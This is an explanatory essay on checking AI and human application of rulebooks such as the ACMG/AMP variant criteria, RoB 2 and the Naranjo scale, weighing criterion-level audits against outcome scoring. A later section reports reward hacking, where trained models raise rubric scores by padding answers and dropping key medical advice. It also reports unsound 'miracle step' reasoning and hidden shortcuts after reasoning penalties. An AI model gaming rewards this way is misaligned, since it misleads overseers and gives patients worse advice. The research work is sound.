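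Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, tested whether written instructions help raters agree. Four raters first assessed five trials of cannabis-based medicines for multiple sclerosis, and agreed slightly less than chance would predict (kappa −0.15). The team then wrote instructions for answering the tool's signalling questions for this disease and treatment, much as a ClinGen panel writes a specification for one gene. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11. The time per trial fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes, although the pilot and writing the instructions had taken about 40 hours.

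The instructions probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The larger improvement was measured on different trials, which may have been easier, and the raters had more practice by then. No comparison group worked without the instructions.

### Language models on RoB 2

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three reviewers who had trained together for a week. The reviewers judged 40 trials separately and then agreed on reference answers. Half of the trials concerned the effect of assignment to the intervention and half the effect of adhering to it. The model judged each domain directly, and the researchers also ran the RoB 2 algorithm on the model's answers to the signalling questions.

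| Domain | Kappa between people, 2020 | Kappa between people, 2025 | Model's direct judgement correct | Algorithm on model's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.45 | 0.67 | 85% | 85% |
| Deviations (assignment) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 65% | 68% |
| Deviations (adhering) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 55% | 95% |
| Missing data | 0.22 | 0.87 | 84% | 84% |
| Measurement | 0.22–0.30 | 0.61 | 76% | 85% |
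| Selective reporting | 0.30 | 0.58 | 94% | 94% |

The model and the people both did worst on deviations from the intended treatment. The reviewers rated 19 of the 20 adhering trials as high risk in that domain, so a program that always answered "high" would score 95%. This makes the model's jump from 55% to 95% less impressive, but the jump does show that its direct judgements often contradicted its own answers.

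Some of the model's mistakes were clear errors rather than typical differences of opinion. It quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the random list with Excel's RAND function, then answered that the paper gave no information about the method. It also miscounted the participants who had completed a trial, which led to errors in its later answers about missing data. Because the questions branch, a wrong answer can also make the model skip questions. It skipped the next two after wrongly answering that no deviations had arisen from the trial. Huang, Lai and colleagues report that accuracy improved when the model answered one question per response, which supports making each criterion call separately. However, they give no figures for the improvement, and they did not use this method in the main test because of usage limits.

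In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) compared four models from spring 2025 with published judgements on 100 trials and got much worse results. Kappa for the overall judgement ranged from 0.06 for ChatGPT o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0, and the models tended to report more risk than the human reviewers had. The models also failed to find publicly available trial protocols. But when the researchers filled in the published judgement on selective reporting for trials without a protocol, overall agreement hardly improved, so missing protocols do not explain most of the disagreement.

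These kappas are close to the 0.16 among four people in 2020, although the trials were different and the models were compared with finished reviews. The published judgements may also contain errors, since Nyrhi and colleagues did not check how the reviewers had reached them. In *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023) report that Cochrane's editors frequently saw reviewers misapply RoB 2, for example by assessing a whole trial when the tool applies to a single result.

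### Where the steps come apart

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, carried out something close to a criterion-level audit. Their benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, has 626 published expert assessments of results from 201 trials. They checked whether each of ten models skipped the right questions, whether its domain judgements followed from its own answers, and whether its overall judgement followed from its domain judgements. These checks measure whether a model applies the rules consistently to its own answers, so a model could pass all of them with wrong answers about the trial.

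The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the branching rules 98.9% of the time, and its overall judgement fitted the domain judgements in 99.6% of assessments. But every step was consistent in only 45.1% of assessments. Most of the inconsistency came from the domain on deviations from the intended treatment, where the model's judgement matched the algorithm 58.5% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% in the other domains. If errors in the five domains were independent, all five judgements would match in about 47% of assessments. Making the deviations domain perfectly consistent would raise that to about 81%.

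The benchmark may have caused part of this loss. Its printed prompts explain the signalling questions but leave out the algorithm, so the models had to recall it. In one example that the paper counts as a failure, patients and staff knew the treatment, no deviations arose from the trial, and the analysis was appropriate. Gemini answered "low risk", which is correct under Cochrane's table, but the paper gives "some concerns" as the right answer. The prompts also send the model to question 2.4 after "no information" on 2.3, whereas the official version skips it. The paper also counts as an error Gemini's overall rating of "high" after "some concerns" in four domains, although the Cochrane handbook allows that rating.

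Some evidence suggests that the benchmark's version of the algorithm is not badly wrong. For seven of the eight models compared, the labels it derived from the models' answers in the second domain matched the experts' labels more often than the direct judgements did. An auditor could settle this by running Cochrane's table on the models' saved answers.

The paper also states that the stronger models often reached the right domain judgement from answers that implied a different one, but its counts cannot support this. For randomisation, Gemini's direct judgement differed from the algorithm's in about 27 of 554 assessments, yet the paper counts 145 in which exactly one of the two was correct. The two must differ whenever only one is correct, so there can be at most about 27 such assessments.

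A separate test used RoB 1, the older version of the tool, to check whether models cited the same sentences as experts. The paper calls a correct answer a "blind guess" if its evidence overlaps less than 80% with the experts' evidence, and between 32% and 48% of all answers fell into this category. If the experts cited one sentence and the model cited that sentence and one other, the overlap was 50%, so the answer counted as a blind guess. Lowering the required overlap to 10% cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate from about 46% to 3.1%, so most of its blind guesses had cited at least some of the experts' evidence.

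More exact instructions seem to help models as well as people, but the evidence for models is weaker because these studies did not run the same model with and without those instructions. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system that helps reviewers apply the tool. Cochrane's explanations do not cover every possible answer to every question, and the system's developers found that this may bias models towards the explained answers, so they added the missing explanations. Code can turn the answers into a judgement, just as it can add up ACMG/AMP points.

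### The Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale has ten questions. Suppose a patient with a sore throat takes the antibiotic amoxicillin and develops a rash five days later. The doctor examines the rash and stops the drug, and the rash fades. A viral infection could also have caused the rash.

| Question | Yes | No | Do not know | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
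| 2. Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the drug was stopped or an antidote given? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 (not tried) |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 (not tried) |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (not measured) |
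| 8. Did it change in severity with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (not tried) |
| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The total is 4, so the reaction is rated "possible". According to *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug reactions and adverse drug events*, a total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". If another doctor rules out the virus, the answer to question 5 adds 2 points instead of subtracting 1, and the total of 7 makes the reaction "probable". Answering "do not know" would bring the total to 5, which is also "probable".

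The scale also assesses only one drug at a time and does not account for interactions between drugs, as *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* points out. If the patient had started two drugs on the same day, each could count as the alternative cause when the doctor scored the other.

In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven raters applied the scale to 40 cases. Kappa was 0.45, and pairs of raters chose the same band in 43% to 93% of cases. The raters chose "probable" in 61% of assessments and "possible" in 36%, so two people could often agree by chance.

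The same raters then tried a new tool that replaces the points with a flow chart. Agreement between pairs again ranged from 43% to 93%, but the share of "definite" assessments rose from 3% to 45%, and extreme disagreements became more common. The clearer format did not make the raters much more consistent, perhaps because they still had to make the same judgements.

Fewer studies have tested language models on the scale. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* compared a small medical model, Medicine Llama3 8B, with human assessors. In the best of three configurations, the model reasoned through the questions in writing and chose the same band as the assessors for 63.3% of reports. It agreed with them more than 80% of the time on questions 3, 4 and 6 to 9, but only 53% to 64% of the time on questions 2, 5 and 10, and least often on question 1.

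The high figures may reflect missing information more than good judgement. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) found that assessors of 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital answered "unknown" to four of the ten questions more than 85% of the time. A model that always answered "do not know" would agree with the assessors that often on those four questions.

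It is only partly clear whether the model fails on the same questions as people. The seven raters' figures cover the bands and do not show which questions they disagreed on. Question 5 requires medical judgement, so people probably find it hard too. Question 2 usually requires only comparing two dates, which a program could do if the report includes them. More exact instructions might help with question 1, for example by naming the reference work to use when deciding whether earlier reports are conclusive, but neither study tested this.

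### Weights and truth

The ACMG/AMP points are now derived from odds, but neither of these rulebooks has weights derived that way. RoB 2 has no weights, and no calculation links a Naranjo total to a probability. A model can also follow the Naranjo rules and still give a wrong answer. If the rash had begun before the first dose, amoxicillin could not have caused it, but question 2 would subtract only 1 point. With no other likely cause, the total would be 1 − 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the reaction would still be labeled "possible".

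The true answer is also harder to learn later than it is for a genetic variant, where new evidence from other patients can accumulate for years. A trial at high risk of bias may still have produced the right result, and a better trial may give a different result because it enrolled different patients. The most direct test of whether a drug caused a reaction is to give the drug again, which may be dangerous. The result would also answer question 4, so it could not be used to check the full score independently.

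Researchers therefore often have only another opinion to compare with. *Hospitalizations Due to Adverse Drug Events in the Elderly* compared a customised Naranjo scale with the research team's own assessment of 290 hospital admissions. Both methods rated 217 admissions as doubtful, but they agreed on "probable" for only six. The team chose "probable" much more often in its own assessment than when it used the scale, and the comparison cannot show which method was right.

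## Checking each criterion compared with scoring the final answer

Suppose a patient has a missense variant that meets four criteria. It lies in a part of the protein where harmful changes cluster (PM1), no population database contains it (PM2), prediction programs expect damage (PP3), and the patient's symptoms fit the gene closely (PP4). With PM2 at its original moderate strength, the total is 6 points, just enough for "likely pathogenic". An AI system classifying the variant from the same evidence packet misses PM1. It also wrongly applies PM5, because it counts another change at the same position as disease-causing when laboratories still classify that change as uncertain.

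| Criterion | Reference points | AI system's points |
|---|---|---|
| PM1 (location) | 2 | 0 |
| PM2 (rarity) | 2 | 2 |
| PM5 (another harmful change at the same position) | 0 | 2 |
| PP3 (computer prediction) | 1 | 1 |
| PP4 (symptoms) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Outcome scoring counts this answer as correct, while a criterion-level audit finds two errors. The 2015 table would also give both sets of calls the same classification, since each has two moderate and two supporting criteria. PM1 and PP3 can overlap, but their combined 3 points are within the 4-point limit that *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* applies to the pair.

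Errors that cancel out today may stop cancelling out after an update. Suppose a curator notices the missing PM1 and adds it, bringing the laboratory's record to 8 points. Another gene then turns out to explain the patient's symptoms, so PP4 no longer applies. The correct total is now 5, which would classify the variant as uncertain, but the record shows 7 and the variant stays classified as likely pathogenic.

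The auditor has to check the criteria that the system left out as well as those it applied. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares several designs for a model that judges answers. In one, the judge breaks the answer into claims and checks whether a reference answer supports each one. In another, it breaks up the reference and checks whether the answer covers each part. An auditor who used only the first approach would find the false PM5 but not the missing PM1.

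The result also depends on which metric the auditor uses. The system made 26 of the 28 criterion calls correctly, or 93%, but a program that always answered "not met" would score 86%. F1 is a more realistic measure. The system applied four criteria, three of them correctly, and found three of the four in the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

### When an error changes the label

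A single small error can also change the label when two larger ones would not. If the system had missed only PP4, the total would have been 5 and the variant would have been labeled uncertain. The same mistake on a variant with 8 points would leave 7, which is still likely pathogenic.

The table shows which errors change a label under the 2020 cut-offs.

| Size of the error | Points left out, correct total 6 to 9 | Points wrongly added, correct total 0 to 5 |
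|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Label changes only at 6 | Label changes only at 5 |
| 2 points | Label changes at 6 and 7 | Label changes at 4 and 5 |
| 4 points | Label changes at every total | Label changes at 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

If likely pathogenic variants were spread evenly over the four totals, outcome scoring would detect a missing supporting criterion a quarter of the time and a missing moderate one half the time. These shares would change if real variants are spread differently, as they may be. A model that never applied PM2 at moderate strength, but made every other call correctly, would still label every likely pathogenic variant with 8 or 9 points correctly.

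Several calls together produce a similar effect. For the variant above, suppose a model makes five independent calls, each right 90% of the time: the four criteria that apply and PM5, which does not. The label is then correct in three situations:

- All five calls are right (0.9⁵ = 59.0% of cases).
- The only error is a false PM5, which raises the total to 8 (6.6%).
- The model wrongly applies PM5 and misses criteria worth 1 or 2 points, so the total stays at 6 or 7 (3.0%).

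The label is right 69% of the time, and about one in seven correct labels comes with at least one wrong call. If the variant met a strong PS3 instead of PM1, its correct total would be 8. With the same skill, the model would then get the label right 83% of the time, and nearly three in ten correct labels would come with at least one wrong call. Label accuracy therefore depends partly on how close the test variants are to a cut-off, and this alone can make two benchmarks rank the same models differently.

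Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that chooses a label first and then makes its calls fit that label will make more errors that cancel out than this calculation predicts. Label accuracy can also look lower than call accuracy, as it did for Gemini in the five-criterion test, partly because of faults in the reference.

Rarely relevant criteria are hard to test with either method. If a criterion is relevant in 4% of cases, 100 randomly chosen variants contain about four tests of it. A model that fails all four loses at most 4 percentage points of label accuracy, which is within the margin of error for 100 cases. Checking each criterion shows the four calls separately, but even if all four are right, the true error rate could be as high as 53%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To show that the rate is below 5%, an auditor needs 59 correct calls without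 an error, or about 1,475 randomly chosen variants. Auditors can use far fewer variants if they select ones for which the criterion is relevant, including some that narrowly fail it.

### What outcome scoring can show

Outcome scoring needs only one reference label per case, and ClinVar supplies many of these for free. It also doesn't require experts to agree on each criterion. If three experts reach "likely pathogenic" through different criteria, their label is still usable, but an auditor would have to settle their differences before checking the criterion calls. However, labels are scarce for many genes. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* reports that only four of 28 variants in *STK11*, a gene that often mutates in lung cancer, had a definitive ClinVar classification at the time.

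The most important advantage of outcome scoring is that it can show that the rulebook is wrong. An audit of rule conformity can't do this because it only checks whether the rules were followed. In the pilot of version 4.0, 42% of curators disagreed with the label they had reached for one variant, but such an audit would still count all their labels as correct. Testing a rule requires comparing the labels with information that wasn't used to assign them.

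Large laboratory experiments can provide that information. *Saturation genome editing of BAP1 functionally classifies somatic and germline variants* describes one for *BAP1*, a gene in which some variants raise the risk of cancer. Cells with a damaging variant become rarer during the experiment. This happened for 2,419 of the 2,423 variants that the researchers had reason to consider pathogenic, and for four of the 138 that they considered benign.

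Suppose an AI system classifies 200 *BAP1* variants without using these results, and each variant scores 6 points. An audit finds that every call follows the rules. A score of 6 points corresponds to a 90% probability that a variant is damaging, so about 180 of the 200 should be damaging. If the experiment shows damage for only 140, the error is in the rules, which assign too many points, perhaps because two criteria count the same evidence. Without the audit, nobody could tell whether the error came from the model or the rulebook.

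The experiment is an imperfect standard too. *Workshop report* explains that laboratories validate such experiments on variants they have already classified from other kinds of evidence. If the rulebook mislabels a whole group of variants, the validation can contain the same error. The strength of the evidence also depends on which variants are used for comparison. With the full set, the *BAP1* results count as strong evidence of pathogenicity and very strong evidence of benignity. When the comparison used only missense variants from ClinVar, the experiment agreed with every label, but there were so few variants that the results counted as only moderate evidence in either direction.

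Later reclassification also provides better-informed labels, but only if someone reviews the variant again. Of the 571,850 ClinVar classifications that Harrison and Rehm followed, laboratories changed 0.79% within three and a half years, and only 19 moved between the pathogenic and benign sides. By contrast, *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes* reports a deliberate review of 20 likely pathogenic variants after five years. Six became pathogenic, five stayed the same, eight became uncertain, and one could no longer be classified because its gene's link to the disease was in doubt. Twenty variants are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that many unchanged ClinVar labels have not been reviewed again.

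Reclassification usually applies the same rulebook to more evidence, so it may repeat the rulebook's mistakes. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* uses a more independent check for inherited metabolic diseases. If the labels are right, people who appear to have a disease-causing combination of variants should be about as rare in a general population sample as the diseases are. If there are too many such people, some of the "pathogenic" variants are harmless. By this measure, labels in both databases became more accurate over time. The check can show that a set of labels contains errors, but not which criterion caused them. It also uses population data much like the data behind PM2 and BS1.

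### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

AI researchers have compared the two approaches for longer than geneticists have. They call it outcome supervision when a model learns from whether its final answer is right, and process supervision when it learns from feedback on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on primary-school problems, then had people look for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

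| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with a second model choosing the best solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, with a second model choosing the best solution | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Someone who looked only at the answers would have seen little difference between the two kinds of training. In one solution, a model correctly worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still arrived at the right total of 12 for two days. The rates for wrong steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is the average of two rates: 7.9% if both raters had to see an error, and 31.7% if one was enough.

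Outcome supervision used much less feedback per question, with one to four tokens (short pieces of text) for the final answer compared with hundreds for a written solution. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback is appropriate when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. They also expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A wrong judgment on one criterion is less likely to make the label wrong, because there are only five labels and each covers several total scores.

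Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained one grading model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each choose the best of many solutions to a problem. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, the grader trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the other grader and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

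Those two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback differed. Process supervision did better at every amount of training data, partly because checking final answers rewards solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps.

In that study, Lightman and colleagues used the labels only up to the first wrong step, to keep the comparison simple and the labelling costs similar. This would not suit a genetic audit, because a second error in a classification may cancel the first, so an auditor should check every call.

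More capable models continued to reach right answers by unsound steps. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined such solutions in detail in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. A "miracle step" is a jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. Other errors happen to leave the answer correct, as when a solver "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes.

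On 32 difficult questions, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (13.8%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions for which a smaller model's correct answers had all been unsound. One likely cause is that the model remembers the answer. When the smaller model had to answer without writing any steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other unsound solutions. A model that remembers a variant's label can likewise give the right label without sound reasoning.

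Mang and colleagues then rewarded a model for sound solutions, using a separate list of criteria for each problem. This improved both its answers and its reasoning. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the model solved 62.6% of problems soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for a model that learned only from final answers. Miracle steps became 71% less common.

### HealthBench and the reliability of graders

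People can usually agree on whether a step in mathematics is valid, but agreement is harder to reach on medical advice. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, scores such advice criterion by criterion. It contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer should avoid. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available. The criteria describe a good answer rather than how to weigh evidence, but the grader's task closely resembles a criterion call.

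OpenAI checked the grader against physicians on 34 of the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 physician judgements from this check. The grading model, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, but physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

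Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgements. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself had no certain answer. This supports giving raters complete evidence packets, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

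Replacing human graders with models makes an audit cheaper, but the auditor has to test the models on each criterion. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which concerns student work, substituting a model for one human rater reduced the group's agreement on 12 of 103 criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 600 of 2,793 judgements of research reports. In three quarters of these, Gemini judged a criterion met and Claude did not, so the choice of grader would change the score. The two graders agreed least on the best of the three systems, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.65 for the weakest. Grading may therefore get harder as systems improve and their obvious errors disappear.

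Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria without using human judgements brought AI graders closer to each other but not to people. One possible reason, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), is that human raters follow conventions missing from the text. Teachers who grade essays by language learners, for example, may compare them with other learners' essays, while a model applies the written standard literally. In a genetic audit, the literal reading might be correct, and the experts' habit might depart from the rulebook. Before counting a disagreement as the model's error, the auditor should ask the experts which written rule supports their call.

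### One overall score or a weighted sum

A grader can use criteria without scoring each one separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a list of criteria into a training reward. In the first, a model judges each criterion and a program calculates a weighted sum. In the second, the model reads all the criteria and gives the whole answer one score from 1 to 10.

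The weighted sum and the single score informed by the criteria both improved a small language model, and the single score gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, it was up to 31% better, in relative terms, than a score given without criteria. Gunjal and colleagues describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, because its results depend on weights that are hard to choose.

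In one of their examples, a patient has a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The full correction would be 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The positive criteria are worth 22 points, including 5 for the right dose. An answer that recommends 500 units but meets every other criterion earns 17 points (77%), while a short answer that gives the right dose and explains why a partial correction is safer earns 9 (41%). A physician would surely prefer the second answer, and a grader that gave one overall score could take that into account.

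For grading finished answers, the content of the criteria may matter more than the format. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested the same six checks as a yes-or-no list, as a paragraph that the grader applied to the whole report, and as separate scores from 1 to 5. In all three formats, the grader passed between 95.8% and 97.9% of correct reports and caught every flaw. When a model generated the checks, at most 8.3% of correct reports passed, mostly because the checks demanded things the task had not asked for. Results from a general 1-to-5 scale without specific checks depended heavily on the grader. With a pass mark of 5, one model passed 12.5% of the correct reports and another passed 79.2%.

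Splitting a judgement into parts can make some errors harder to see. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study by Zhang in which graders that judged the whole answer using detailed criteria did better than graders that checked separate pieces, on tasks where completeness mattered. The separate checks could miss something absent from the whole answer. This is less of a problem with the ACMG/AMP guideline because its list of criteria is fixed, so an auditor can go through all 28.

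Separate scores are still needed to find out what went wrong. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score 24 essays by language models and six by Korean students on 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100 and received the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings, but the students had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing. The readers agreed poorly on those three criteria, and the sample was small. Even so, a teacher who saw only the totals would not have known the students had any advantage.

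### Higher scores without better answers

The choice of method matters more when a model is trained on the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, each with its own list of criteria. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

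Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that the grader makes mistakes and the model learns to exploit them. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. A model makes a similar mistake when it applies PS3 to an experiment that shows damage but lacks proper controls.

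The second cause is in the criteria, so a better grader cannot remove it. In the lists the researchers examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something and 8.6% concerned accuracy or things to leave out, so a model could gain points by writing more. The ACMG/AMP guideline is more balanced, with 12 of its 28 criteria counting against pathogenicity. An audit can also penalise each criterion that a model wrongly applies.

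*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the weighted sum itself contributes to the problem. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions, and in several runs they kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined them. On HealthBench, they measured coverage, the score on criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness, the score on the general criteria that physicians had agreed on. The general criteria were not used in training.

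| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| One overall score, with all criteria in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness, because shorter answers scored hardly better.

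An experiment on 300 cases, run before training, shows why the sum was easy to exploit. Adding the name of a relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore omit the central advice and still increase its reward by adding a few medical terms.

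The criteria stayed the same, so the comparison is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the damage. It did not cause all of it, since even the best alternative left appropriateness far below its starting point, although the untrained model's cautious answers also missed most of the specific criteria. The weighted sum reduced appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but increased it in writing. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still describes rewards based on criteria as less prone to this kind of exploitation than rewards that imitate people's overall preferences, so the results are not a reason to return to preference-based rewards.

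Adding points is less of a problem in the ACMG/AMP guideline than in these rewards. The guideline's points represent odds, so four independent pieces of supporting evidence can replace one strong piece. This reasoning does not apply to the audit score. A correct "not met" for BA1 should not make up for a missed PVS1, but an average over 28 calls gives every call equal weight. Training a model on that average would reward it for rejecting rare criteria, since "not met" is nearly always right for them.

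It is safer to report precision and recall for each criterion, along with the share of variants for which every call is correct. The developer should also keep the written reasons out of the reward, because in the Google run a penalty on reasoning was followed by more unmentioned shortcuts.

### What each method answers and costs

Neither method replaces the other, because they answer different questions.

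| Question | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system reach the reference label? | Outcome scoring | One label per case, often already public |
| Does the label follow from the system's own calls? | Recomputing the total | Almost nothing |
| Does the system apply each criterion as written? | Criterion-level audit | Expert time to agree on the reference calls |
| Are the rules or weights themselves wrong? | Outcome scoring against independent evidence, after an audit of the calls | Laboratory experiments or years of follow-up |
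| Did the stated evidence influence the decision? | Repeated runs with changed evidence packets | Several extra runs per case |

Expert time is by far the largest expense. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians, 135 people in total, each graded answers to the same 250 cases. There were 5,750 answers with up to 30 criteria each, and agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. Automatic grading is much cheaper, but it also takes more work when each criterion is checked separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check 41,180 criteria for 3,474 of Google's AI-generated medical summaries. Each criterion took a separate request, so the checks needed about 12 times as many requests as one overall judgement per summary.

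An auditor can reduce the work by using outcome scoring to choose which forms to check. Suppose a laboratory tests a system on 1,000 variants like the one at the start of this section, with five independent calls that are each right 90% of the time. About 410 of the completed forms contain an error. Outcome scoring flags 314 of them because the label is wrong, and the other 96 are among the 686 forms with a correct label. An auditor who examined only the forms with wrong labels would miss nearly a quarter of the flawed forms.

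An auditor who also checked a random sample of 100 forms with correct labels would find about 14 of the hidden errors, enough to estimate their rate to within about 7 percentage points. At Murugan's figure of 80 minutes for a hard variant, checking these 414 forms would take one expert about 550 hours, compared with more than 1,300 for all 1,000. The sample has to be random because the auditor could learn little about the rest from forms chosen for looking suspicious, and errors that cancel out leave nothing suspicious in the total or the label.
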